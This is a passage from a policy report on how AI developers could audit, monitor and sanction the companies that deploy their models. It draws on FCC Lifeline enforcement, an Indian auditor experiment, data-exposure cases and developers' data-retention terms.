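Lifeline uses both kinds of selection. Its payment reviews rely on statistical samples. Under an FCC rule reproduced by FindLaw, USAC also uses risk-based criteria to choose carriers that must obtain an outside audit every two years. An AI developer could do the same by auditing 59 deployers at random each year and spending the rest of its audit budget on the riskiest ones. It should report the two sets of results separately.

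### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a deployer hires its own auditor, the auditor may lose a customer by reporting a violation. Many industries, including financial accounting, accept this arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, nobody involved trusted the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant,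 the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
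3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check whether auditors reported honestly under the old system, engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants still in it. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed the plant meeting the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

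Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But Duflo and colleagues introduced its four parts together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor picked at random would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the work.

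The false readings in Gujarat suggest another pattern to look for in AI deployers' records. A deployer that invents its results may prefer a believable number to a perfect one. If a rule allows one wrong answer in 100 and hundreds of deployers report exactly that rate, the developer should repeat some of their tests.

A developer could copy most of the Gujarat system. It could charge deployers an audit fee, put the money into a common fund, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. The second auditor would need to test the same version of the product and run enough conversations to tell a false report from ordinary variation in the model's replies.

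Deciding who should run such a system is harder. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, and the regulator had no reason to want a polluting plant to pass. But a developer would lose revenue by suspending a large deployer, which gives it a reason to want that deployer to pass. An independent body would be better suited to assign auditors and check their work, at least for the developer's biggest customers. If the developer sold a competing product, deployers might also trust the independent body's decisions more than the developer's.

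Some recent proposals for AI audits focus on what the auditor can see, including the sealed hardware that Schnabl and colleagues designed and the internal probes that Seth and Sankarapu favour. Better access would help an honest auditor but would not stop a company from hiring a lenient one. Signed test records would at least make it harder for the auditor to invent a score, which would have helped in Gujarat.

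### When audits punish paperwork errors

Carriers complain that USAC's audits are expensive and find little. Broadband Breakfast's *USAC Audits Are ‘Kafkaesque,’ Industry Tells FCC* (2026) reports examples that trade groups gave the FCC in May 2026. One carrier spent nearly $150,000 on consultants to defend itself in an audit that produced a finding of 14 cents. A cooperative that received about $21,000 in Lifeline support spent an estimated $29,000 responding to a review. Another company repeatedly had to supply data within 48 hours, sometimes data that the auditors already had.

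USTelecom, a trade association, said that different audit firms interpreted the same rules differently. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, called the process "audit roulette". Former FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly argues in Broadband Breakfast's *O’Rielly Warns that Regulatory Burdens May Hinder Lifeline Participation* (2025) that Lifeline contractors rely on outside data about consumers, and that inconsistencies in that data can expose well-meaning companies to accusations of fraud.

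Trade groups pick their worst cases, and an audit that finds 14 cents may also show that the company was honest. But USAC's own figures on its oldest audits support the complaint about delays, and the FCC's figures support some of the complaint about paperwork. Inadequate documents about eligibility or usage accounted for 87% of Lifeline's improper payment rate in 2025. One example was a benefit card dated more than a year from the enrolment, though its holder may well have qualified.

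Missing paperwork can hide real violations too. In another of the FCC's examples, a carrier's documents do not show that a subscriber used the service in the previous 30 days. The carrier may have lost the record, or it may be claiming a subsidy for an unused phone, and the auditor cannot tell which from the file.

When a deployer's records are missing, an AI developer can often use other evidence to determine whether the deployer broke a safety rule. If a toymaker has lost a week of filter logs, the developer may have its own record of whether the filter ran, or it can test the toy. It could give the toymaker 14 days to fix the record-keeping problem and treat the gap as a safety violation only if other evidence also suggests the filter didn't run. The developer should be less lenient with a deployer that never has the logs for the days an auditor asks about.

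The cost of an audit should also depend on the deployer's size and risk. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association wants the FCC to exempt companies that receive $50,000 or less a year from random audits. That would spare the cooperative with the $29,000 bill, but small companies would then know that nobody will check them. A short audit of two or three records would be better. For an AI deployer, these could be the current system instructions, one day's filter log and the latest complaints. The developer should also set itself a deadline, and close the audit if it misses the deadline without good reason.

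### Good controls on paper

Complete paperwork doesn't prove that a program works either. GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025), released in January 2026, examined five federal programs for nine ways of preventing fraud and waste, including regular risk assessments, a written antifraud strategy and audits. E-Rate, the subsidy for schools and libraries, was the only program with documented procedures for all nine. Broadband Breakfast's *GAO* (2026) reported this as a finding that E-Rate's antifraud measures were adequate.

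GAO judged the design of E-Rate's fraud controls and did not estimate how much fraud the program suffers. A program received only partial credit for a practice it carried out but had not written into its procedures. Judging design is a reasonable way to check whether managers have thought about fraud, but a program can get full marks and still have serious gaps. In March 2025, FCC OIG was still asking for a central online collection of the bids that companies submit for E-Rate contracts, so that investigators could spot faked documents and rigged competitions. It first recommended collecting and releasing the bids in January 2017.

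A developer that audits a toymaker's procedures could similarly confirm that the toymaker has a safety officer, a risk assessment and a plan for handling complaints. These are worth having, but the developer would still need to buy the toy to find out what it says to children.

The Department of Commerce, which runs a subsidy program for computer chip factories, disputed GAO's emphasis on audits that recover money after payment. It argued that screening before payment prevents fraud better and that recovery audits would not be worth the effort. GAO still thought Commerce should have considered them. The argument for checking first is stronger for AI products than for subsidies, because a developer cannot undo a conversation that a child has already had, whereas USAC can recover an overpayment.

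## Checking what deployers do with data

A tester can notice when a toymaker switches off a filter, because its talking bear's replies change. But testing the bear won't reveal that someone at the company sent an advertiser a copy of a month of children's conversations, because the bear talks as it did before. The original recordings also stay where they were, so nobody finds anything missing.

The data restrictions in a developer's contract usually come down to four duties. The table shows what evidence each one leaves.

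| Duty | What a customer or tester can see | What logs can show | What only an inspection can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect only what the product needs | The questions at sign-up, and when the device sends data | Which details and recordings reach the company | Whether the company buys or infers more about the child |
| Delete it on time | Whether old conversations still appear in the account | When deletions ran, and the age of the oldest record | Backups, exports and copies on employees' machines |
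| Do not share it | Advertising sent to an address that only this company had | Transfers to other companies | Contracts, payments and copies that left by another route |
| Do not train on it | Occasionally, a model that repeats a planted phrase | Programs that read the stored conversations in bulk | The training files and where they came from |

Outside tests can prove a violation but can rarely prove compliance. For example, if a test address receives no advertising, the deployer may still have shared it with a company that doesn't send any.

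### Lifeline applicants' documents on an open server

TerraCom and YourTel were Lifeline carriers that shared some shareholders and managers. Applicants sent them Social Security numbers, driver's licences, tax returns and divorce decrees to prove they qualified. Both carriers said on their websites that they had "implemented technology and security features to safeguard the privacy" of this information.

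The carriers left storage of applicants' files to Vcare, a call-centre firm hired through a company they jointly owned. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014), from about September 2012 to April 2013 the files sat on servers that anyone could reach over the internet, with no password or encryption. In early 2013 a reporter for Scripps Howard News Service found one applicant's file through a Google search. Scripps then shortened the file's web address to reach the whole directory and retrieved at least 128,066 records. After Scripps told the carriers about the exposed files, their lawyer sent a letter calling its reporters "hackers".

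The carriers never established who else had looked. In May 2013 they told FCC staff that outsiders had opened 343 people's records, but by November their best estimate was 128,066. The access records showed visits from Russia and Ukraine, though the carriers suggested that some unidentified visitors were their own staff working from home. They notified only 35,129 of the roughly 305,000 people whose files had been exposed.

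In June 2014, 14 months after the server was secured, copies of two applications were still on the Internet Archive, a library that automatically saves public web pages.

The FCC proposed a fine of $10 million in October 2014. It rejected the carriers' argument that people who had only applied were not yet customers. That decision matters because rejected applicants have handed over the same documents as accepted ones. Commissioner Ajit Pai dissented because the FCC had no existing rule on protecting such information, writing that an agency "cannot at once invent and enforce a legal obligation".

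The carriers settled in July 2015 for $3.5 million, or about $11 for each person affected, and admitted the violations for purposes of FCC enforcement. The payment also covered a separate case about YourTel's failure to drop duplicate subscribers on time. According to the FCC's *Order* (2015), the carriers said Vcare had used firewalls and encrypted a database of names, but had forgotten to password-protect some of the data while updating its servers.

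The settlement required the carriers to collect as little data as possible and keep it no longer than necessary. They also had to bind their suppliers to equally strict protections, check those suppliers at least every quarter and have an outside firm audit their own security within 90 days. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O’Rielly on TerraCom/YourTel Settlement*, O’Rielly (2015) objected that other companies would have to follow these terms without a chance to comment on them. An AI developer can avoid both commissioners' complaints by writing such duties into its contracts with deployers before anything goes wrong.

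### Children's conversations on an open website

In January 2026 Wired reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had used an ordinary Google account to log in to a website run by the toymaker Bondu and could read children's conversations with the company's AI toys. Bondu confirmed that more than 50,000 transcripts had been accessible. The company took the site down, added proper login checks and said it had found no sign that anyone else had got in.

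A developer could have tested Bondu's toy for months without finding the fault, because it had nothing to do with the toy's replies. Bondu's site existed partly to show parents what the toy had said to their children, so the company had to keep transcripts. A toymaker could delete transcripts after a week, which would still let parents review recent conversations and would leave far less for an intruder to find.

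### What developers and cloud platforms promise

The large developers' promises cover only what they do with data themselves. OpenAI has not trained on data from API customers since March 2023 unless they opt in. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft make similar promises to their cloud customers. These promises don't stop a toymaker from training on its own copy of the conversations or keeping them for ten years.

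How long the developer keeps its copy can depend on which features the deployer uses. These are OpenAI's terms as of November 2026.

| What the deployer uses | How long OpenAI normally keeps the content | Available with zero retention? |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | About 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Turning speech into text | It doesn't | Yes |
| Turning text into speech | Up to 30 days | Yes |
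| Conversations stored with OpenAI | Until the deployer deletes them | No |
| Uploaded files | Until the deployer deletes them or they expire | No |

*Zero data retention* means the developer discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. OpenAI has to approve each customer for it. Even with approval, a toy that uses the stored-conversation feature leaves its conversations on OpenAI's servers until the toymaker deletes them. OpenAI also keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and anything the product sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's own policy. So a toymaker could have a zero-retention agreement and still mislead parents by advertising that nobody stores their child's conversations.

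Anthropic's 30-day minimum for retaining data from its Fable and Mythos models also applies by default to the versions it designated in November 2026, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that some products built on Claude may pass on the temporary zero-retention option to their own business customers. Two schools using the same AI tutor could therefore have different retention terms, and the deployer's records should show each school's terms.

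The US government has tried to write such duties into its own purchasing contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, proposed a clause that would bar AI contractors from training models on government data and make them answerable for the developers whose models they supply. A contractor that resells a model would therefore need matching promises from the developer, the reverse of the usual flow-down clause. The proposal went out for public comment that spring, so the text may have changed since.

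### What each check proves

*Planted records* are the best way for an outsider to test whether a company shares its users' data. The tester opens accounts under invented names and gives each one an email address used nowhere else. Suppose the company passes 20% of its accounts to a marketer, which emails half of them. Each planted account then has a 10% chance of receiving an advertisement, and if the tester plants 50 accounts, the chance that at least one receives an advertisement is about 99.5%.

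An advertisement proves that the address got out, but not that the company sold it. A thief or a careless supplier could also be responsible, as TerraCom's case suggests. If the company cooperates, an auditor can narrow down the source by giving each supplier a different set of invented customers.

A similar trick can reveal whether a company trained a model on conversations with its product. The tester writes 1,000 similar sentences, each with a different random number, then picks one at random and uses it in many conversations with the product. If the company later releases a model, the tester measures the probability it assigns to each sentence. If the model was not trained on the planted sentence, that sentence has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test can miss training, because a model may not memorise a sentence it was trained on and the company may remove numbers from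 its training data. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a toymaker is unlikely to provide unless the contract requires it.

A parent can start a *deletion test* by deleting the account, then signing up again to see whether the toy still uses information about the child, or by requesting a copy of the data where they have a legal right to one. If the toy still uses the old information, deletion failed. Otherwise, the company has at least removed the data from the part of the system that runs the toy. Checking backups, analytics systems and suppliers' databases is harder, because an auditor needs a list of deleted test accounts and permission to search for them.

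An auditor can also check retention by counting stored conversations, without reading them. If the homework tutor has 10,000 conversations a day and must delete each one after 30 days, it should hold about 300,000. If its database holds 2 million, the company is keeping conversations for roughly 200 days, or keeping extra copies.

Supplier lists show which companies a deployer admits to using. A tester can compare the list with the servers that a toy contacts over a home network, though encryption usually hides what the toy sends. This comparison misses data that the toymaker later passes on from its own servers. Selling data normally brings in payments, which are harder to hide. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether carriers should disclose revenue from selling customer information when they apply to join Lifeline. A developer could ask deployers to disclose such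 revenue and have an auditor look for it in their accounts.

*Access logs* record who opened which files. They can expose an employee who reads conversations for no good reason, or a program that copies the whole database every night. They cannot show what someone did with a file after opening it, and even the number of people affected can remain uncertain, as it did for TerraCom. A deployer should send a copy of the log to a system that its administrators cannot edit, so that an insider cannot erase the evidence.

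*Security certification* usually means that an outside firm has examined a company's security controls. Some certificates describe the controls on one day, and others cover several months of operation. Both kinds are useful, but the buyer should check which systems a certificate covers, because one for the toymaker's office network doesn't show that a supplier's server is secure. Certification also doesn't settle how a company uses data, since a company can store conversations very securely and still sell them to advertisers under contract.

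Attestation could add stronger evidence by showing that a server runs software with no function for saving conversations. But it covers only that server, and the toy could still send a second copy of the audio elsewhere.

For a toymaker, planted accounts and a count of stored conversations would probably be the best value, because both are cheap and neither requires anyone to read what a child said. Certification makes more sense for a supplier that handles data for dozens of toymakers, since one audit can cover all of them.

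### When checking means reading people's data

According to USAC's *Record Keeping*, Lifeline carriers could not keep copies of eligibility documents before February 17, 2016. Under that rule, many of the scans on Vcare's servers should not have been there. Carriers now have to keep these copies for as long as the subscriber has service, and for at least three years, so a mistake like Vcare's would expose documents that the carrier was required to keep.

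Checking eligibility against a database avoids some of this, because nobody has to send a scan. In the last quarter of 2025, database links confirmed about 45% of Lifeline applications automatically, according to USAC figures cited by the consumer group Public Knowledge (2026) in a joint filing with nine other organisations.

Usage data raises the same conflict. The FCC has asked what data it would need if carriers had to prove usage with each claim, how to protect subscribers' privacy, and whether a sample would be enough. Public Knowledge and its co-signers fear that usage tracking and full Social Security numbers would make enrolment more "invasive, and punitive" in a program that only 21% of eligible households use.

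Their fear seems better founded for Social Security numbers, which applicants must provide before they receive anything, than for usage records. Carriers already track usage on free plans. To prove that a sampled subscriber used the service, a carrier could report just the date of the last qualifying use and whether it was a call, a text or data. USAC would not need to know whom the subscriber called, and it could ask for the original records only when something looked wrong. But a privacy rule that blocked even this short report would leave USAC relying on the carrier's word, much as California's limits on sharing Social Security numbers left the FCC unable to check the state's decisions.

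AI developers face a similar difficulty because they have promised not to keep customers' conversations. OpenAI's terms make customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. That may be reasonable for a bank whose users are its own employees, but it leaves a toymaker to check a product it profits from, much as Lifeline carriers checked their own subscribers' eligibility before the National Verifier.

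In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse without OpenAI retaining customers' conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks on zero-retention customers looked at each exchange separately, so they could miss someone who spread a harmful task over many requests. Under the new system, conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for instance to appeal against a suspension.

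Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic announced its own version within weeks. The two systems alert different people to a problem. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to find people to handle them.

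Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose access keys were stolen, but badly when the customer is breaking the rules. A toymaker that deliberately loosened its bear's instructions would learn little from an alert about them. Anthropic would still have its own classifier results, but for consumer products the developer should also receive at least the category and severity of each alert, as OpenAI does.

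Customers have to trust these systems too. When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check whether the software found patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper. A paper can show that the design makes sense, but an independent auditor would have to confirm that the running system follows it.

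### Ways to look at less

The developer can begin with totals. A monthly report from the tutor might give the number of conversations, blocked replies, deletions and complaints, which is enough to spot most oddities worth investigating. But totals for small groups can expose individuals. If a school has 12 pupils using the tutor and the report lists one conversation about self-harm, a teacher may be able to guess whose it was. The report should therefore combine small schools or leave out counts below a set number, such as ten.

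A deployer that holds its own logs could alter them before an inspection. To detect this without seeing the contents, the developer can ask for a hash of each day's log at midnight, and an auditor can later check the log against it. The hash cannot show that the log was complete when it was hashed, but the developer knows how many requests it processed that day. If the developer processed 10,000 requests and the log contains 9,200, the deployer has to explain why 800 are missing.

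Reviewers should then read a conversation only after it has been flagged. The tutor is expected to have about 600 blocked replies a month, so they would open about 0.2% of its conversations. The contract can specify who may read them, require a written reason, and require reviewers to delete any copies once the case is closed. A school might accept reviewers from an independent firm more readily than the developer's own staff.

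Reading only flagged conversations would miss whatever the filter misses. If the developer also read a random sample of 100 unflagged conversations each month, it would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of them, but it would be reading the words of 100 children who had triggered no alert. Test accounts are a better place to look, because the developer can read its testers' entire conversations with the tutor without reading anything a child wrote.

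## Correcting, penalising and cutting off deployers

When a test, audit or log shows that a deployer broke a rule, the developer has to decide how severely to respond. A toymaker that lost a week of filter logs needs a deadline to fix its logging, while one that sold children's conversations to advertisers should probably lose access to the model. The FCC has used many responses between those two against phone companies, and its cases show how long these responses take and how carriers try to evade them.

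### Eight steps, from a warning to prosecution

| Step | Telecom example | Equivalent for an AI deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Letters of inquiry about dead and duplicate subscribers, February 2026 | A message that names the broken clause and includes the failed replies |
| Deadline for repair | 90 days for TerraCom and YourTel to get an outside security audit | 24 hours to switch off a harmful feature, 14 days to fix it |
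| Limit on growth | No new Lifeline customers for IM Telecom, July 2026 | A cap on traffic, and no new products |
| Repayment or fine | $200 million over Sprint's claims, 2020 | Refunds to customers, and the cost of retesting |
| Suspension | Q Link, November 2024 | No access until the product passes a new test |
| Termination | Total Call Mobile's exit from Lifeline, December 2016 | The contract ends |
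| Exclusion | Permanent ban on Q Link and its owner, December 2025 | A ban on the owners, under any company name and through any channel |
| Prosecution | Five years in prison for Q Link's chief executive, July 2025 | Referral to a regulator or prosecutor |

The order is only a default. A toy that talks to children about sex should go straight to suspension, and prosecutors decide for themselves when to act.

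When it announced the February 2026 cases, the FCC (2026) described a letter of inquiry as the first step of any such investigation. In July it proposed fining Torch Wireless $100,000 for apparently failing to answer a letter fully and on time. An AI contract needs a similar penalty, because a deployer with something to hide may otherwise do best by not replying.

A carrier that pays more to settle may still stay in the subsidy programme. The FCC proposed to fine Total Call Mobile about $51 million in April 2016, and the carrier settled that December for $30 million and left Lifeline. T-Mobile agreed to pay $200 million over Sprint's claims, but Sprint's brand, Assurance Wireless, was still advertising Lifeline plans in 2023, according to the FCC. One possible reason is that removing a large carrier leaves many customers without service.

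In October 2026 the FCC proposed fines of $7.45 million against TAG Mobility and $2.67 million against AirVoice Wireless. Keith reports that it accused them of false statements, false certifications and duplicate claims. *FCC Proposes $5.47 Million Fine for Alleged Lifeline Fraud* (Keith, 2026) reports that in December the FCC proposed fining AmeriMex $5.47 million for claiming subsidies for at least 486 dead people, some registered at false or made-up addresses. The FCC had recently proposed more than $4 million in penalties against another carrier, Boomerang Wireless.

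The FCC's *Notice of Suspension and Commencement of Proposed Debarment Proceedings; Federal Lifeline Program* (2024) lists Boomerang among the five carriers whose compliance plans the FCC approved together in 2012. Four of the five have now been sanctioned or faced a proposed sanction.

### How long the sanctions took

The FCC rarely publishes the date when a violation began, so the table uses the best available starting point for each case. For three carriers, that is the year in the FCC's file number, which seems to be when the investigation opened. The delays listed for those three carriers leave out any time before the FCC noticed the problem.

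| Carrier | Starting point | Sanction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriMex | Last disputed claims, August 2026 | Fine proposed, December 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| Sprint | File from 2019 | Settlement, November 2020 | 1 to 2 years |
| TracFone | Reported itself in 2021 | Settlement, November 2023 | About 2 years |
| Total Call Mobile | File from 2014 | Settlement, December 2016 | 2 to 3 years |
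| American Broadband | File from 2017 | Settlement, June 2022 | About 5 years |
| Q Link | End of the fraud period, 2019 | Suspension, November 2024 | Nearly 5 years |

TracFone's case is discouraging because the company itself told the FCC about the problems, shortly after Verizon bought it, according to The Desk's *Verizon-owned TracFone to pay $23.5 million over Lifeline issues* (2023). The AmeriMex case moved much faster, perhaps because death records are easy to compare with a list of subscribers, but a proposed fine is only the start of that case.

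Q Link received about $619 million from Lifeline between 2013 and 2019. Roughly 21% of it, or $130 million, came from fraud. The company pleaded guilty on October 15, 2024, and the FCC suspended it 24 days later. In January 2025 Q Link agreed not to contest a ban, but the FCC did not issue its *Notice of Debarment* (2025) until December 5. That last delay did little harm, since the suspension had already stopped the payments.

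The FCC's own rules caused some of the earlier delay, because they allowed it to exclude a company from the subsidy programs only after a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. The FCC had proposed a $62 million fine against Q Link in January 2023 over a different subsidy program, but a proposed fine was not grounds for exclusion. USAC's *Suspensions & Debarments* lists no bans between December 2014 and Q Link's in December 2025.

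The FCC proposed to change this in 2019 and did so in March 2026. *Modernizing Suspension and Debarment Rules* (2026) lets the FCC suspend a company on "adequate evidence" of wrongdoing if the public interest requires immediate action. To ban a company, typically for up to three years, the FCC must show that the wrongdoing more likely than not occurred. For less serious misconduct, it can restrict a company's role in FCC programs without excluding it from other federal programs. The rules also cover owners, managers, and contractors such as marketing firms if they play a significant part in the claims.

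An AI developer's contract can let it act against a deployer on its own evidence, without waiting for a court. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. For most deployers, the longer delay will be the time before anyone tests the product.

### The freeze on IM Telecom

On July 27, 2026, the FCC barred IM Telecom from enrolling new Lifeline customers. The company had received more than $262 million from the program since 2024, or about $8.5 million a month, which made it one of Lifeline's largest recipients.

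The FCC said IM Telecom had apparently switched thousands of former subscribers back from another carrier without their consent. It also accused the company of enrolling people who had not clearly agreed, changing control of the company without permission, and creating a payment scheme to avoid the rule on unused phones. The FCC said IM Telecom had apparently used bots to get around earlier limits on its suspicious applications, enrolments and transfers.

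The bots matter most for AI developers because they suggest that a milder sanction had already failed. A developer that caps a deployer's traffic should check a few weeks later whether similar traffic has appeared under new accounts.

According to its release, the FCC barred IM Telecom only from enrolling new Lifeline subscribers and left further action open. Law360's *FCC Pulls Major Provider From Lifeline, Citing Violations* overstated the decision, reporting that the FCC had banned the company from the program. If IM Telecom kept claiming subsidies for its existing subscribers and lost 3% of them a month, it would still collect about $87 million over the following year.

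That may not happen, because the FCC was also working with IM Telecom to transfer its remaining subscribers to other carriers, according to Broadband Breakfast. If they all move, the freeze will have much the same effect as a ban.

The allegations remain unproven. IM Telecom's majority owner, KonaTel, and its minority owner, Excess Telecom, did not answer Broadband Breakfast's request for comment. Federal agents had searched several people associated with IM Telecom that month, and California and Oregon had sent the company cease-and-desist letters. Two days after the FCC's announcement, staff at the Florida Public Service Commission asked to open a case over an apparent violation of a 2024 state order, attaching the FCC's press release to their *Request to Establish Docket* (2026).

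AI developers could help one another in the same way by publishing the names of deployers they suspend. A cloud platform that provides another developer's model to the same toymaker would then know to check the toymaker.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it earns:

p × F > G

To deter a violation, the total penalty, including any repayment, must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If a toymaker earns an extra $100,000 by removing a filter and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $2 million. If the chance is 40%, a penalty just over $250,000 is enough.

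More testing can therefore replace much of the penalty. The 50-prompt test described earlier catches about 89% of products that lack the filter. If a developer ran it once a year on a random tenth of its deployers, it would have about a 9% chance of catching the toymaker and would need a penalty of about $1.1 million. If it tested half of them, a penalty of $225,000 would be enough.

The FCC's fines look very large by this measure, at least as proposed. At the standard rate of $9.25 a month per subscriber, AmeriMex would have received at most about $49,000 for 486 dead subscribers over 11 months. The proposed fine is about 110 times that amount, so it would deter a carrier with even a 1% chance of being caught and paying in full.

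But carriers often pay less than the FCC first proposes. Total Call Mobile paid about 59% of its proposed fine, and TerraCom and YourTel paid 35% of theirs. Delay weakens a penalty further. If a company values money next year at 10% less than money now, a $2 million fine five years away deters it about as much as a $1.2 million fine today.

Q Link's repayments would not have deterred it even if it had been certain of getting caught. The plea agreement required it to repay Lifeline $109.6 million, less than the roughly $130 million it received through fraud. The Justice Department said the company and its chief executive paid $128 million in total. The chief executive's prison sentence was probably the stronger deterrent, and AI developers have no equivalent penalty to impose on deployers.

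A developer can't rely on a $2 million penalty clause in its contract with a deployer, because US courts generally enforce agreed damages only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the developer's loss, and they may strike out a sum meant to punish. The developer can charge for retesting, withdraw discounts and require the deployer to refund customers, but its main threat is still to stop supplying the model.

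### Why closing an account may not be enough

That threat is weaker when the deployer can easily replace the model. Suppose a toymaker makes a profit of $10,000 a week from its bear and needs two weeks to connect a competitor's model. Closing its account would cost it $20,000 plus some retesting, well short of the $250,000 needed to deter it at a 40% chance of detection. The cost would be even lower if the toymaker could sign up again under another name or had a copy of an open-weights model, which nobody can take back.

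The FCC can sometimes shut a company out of the whole market. Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* reports that the FCC blocked a Denver company from operating in the United States because the company had not shown how it would stop illegal automated calls. AI developers would come closer to that power if they shared a list of banned deployers. But competitors that agree on whom to refuse could face antitrust complaints, and one developer's mistake could leave an innocent company with no supplier. Developers could instead share the evidence and let each one decide whether to ban a deployer.

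Most developers disclose little about enforcement, so it is hard to tell how often they act against deployers. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal and how many appeals succeed, but these totals don't separate people who misuse a chatbot from companies that build products. A more useful report would state how many deployers the developer warned, suspended and cut off, and how long it typically took to act after finding a violation.

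Such a report should also divide deployers by how much they spend, because a developer stands to lose the most revenue by suspending its largest customers. If it suspended 40% of small customers with confirmed violations but only 5% of large ones, outsiders would have good reason to suspect favouritism. The developer can reduce the temptation to favour large customers by keeping its sales staff out of these decisions, or by letting an outside body decide about the largest ones.

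### When the developer should share the liability

A developer that is liable for some of the harm its deployers cause has a financial reason to give up a profitable customer. If a deployer brings in $2 million a year in profit and the developer expects to pay $3 million a year towards the harm that deployer causes, suspending the deployer saves the developer $1 million a year.

Making the developer liable for everything would go too far. If a toymaker signs up under a false name and secretly sends children's questions to a second model, the developer has little chance to prevent the harm. Developers that had to pay for such cases would probably refuse small or unusual customers.

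The case for sharing liability is much stronger when the developer knew about the violation and kept supplying the model. If PIRG sends a developer recordings of a toy bear describing sexual fetishes and the bear still runs on the same account a month later, the developer should pay part of the cost of any harm after the warning. It should also be liable if its own part of the system failed, such as an age filter on its servers, or if it replaced the model without telling the toymaker.

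A rule that considers only what a developer knew would reward developers for not monitoring their deployers. Courts or legislators could instead ask what a developer would have learned from ordinary monitoring. For example, a developer should have questioned a children's product that had 10,000 conversations a day and no blocked replies for six months. The law could also protect developers that test their deployers and act promptly on the results, so that running more tests does not mainly create evidence against them.

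The European Union has moved towards shared liability. Its revised product liability directive, which was due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of the component and the finished product can both be liable. An injured child's family could then claim from either company, and the companies could settle between themselves how to split the compensation. The family would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

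### Money set aside in advance

Penalties and liability do little to deter a company that cannot pay. A toymaker with $300,000 can lose at most $300,000, whatever its contract says. If dropping the filter earns it $100,000, the threat of losing it all deters the toymaker only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three.

The FCC has the same worry about Lifeline carriers without their own networks, because they own little that it could seize. In February 2026 it asked whether these carriers should have to obtain a *letter of credit*, a bank's promise to pay the FCC if the carrier does not. Since 2011 it has required such letters from rural carriers that win High Cost subsidies through a competitive process.

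The FCC has asked but not yet decided whether the amount should depend on the number of subscribers, which banks could issue the letters, and whether it could draw on a letter for any improper payment or only for an unpaid fine. An insurer's bond might serve the same purpose. The FCC also hopes a guarantee would keep customers connected, because a carrier that had to return money could still pay the company whose network it uses.

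For an AI deployer, a guarantee could cover refunds, retesting and compensation for people the product harmed. If a bank charged 2% a year, a $250,000 guarantee would cost $5,000 annually, though the bank might also want security for the full amount. Few two-person firms could afford that. A guarantee makes more sense for resellers and makers of children's products. The developer could reduce the amount after two years without a violation. Guarantees would also make large networks of fake accounts impractical, since each company would need a bank to back it.

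The developer could profit from finding a violation, so it should not decide alone when to collect. An arbitrator should approve each payment, and most of the money should go to the people affected.

### Customers of a suspended deployer

A sanction against a company also affects customers who did nothing wrong. IM Telecom's subscribers could switch to another carrier, and the FCC expected the company to let them keep their phone numbers. Under the March 2026 rules, the FCC will normally end an excluded company's existing business too, but only after customers have had reasonable time to switch. It can make exceptions where no other provider is available.

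AI products are harder to move to another company. A child cannot transfer a talking bear to another toymaker, and a school that loses its homework tutor mid-term may have nothing to replace it. The developer should therefore, where possible, stop only the harmful part of the product. It could switch off the bear's open-ended conversation and leave its prepared stories working, or run the tutor with the strictest filter for 30 days while the school looks for an alternative.

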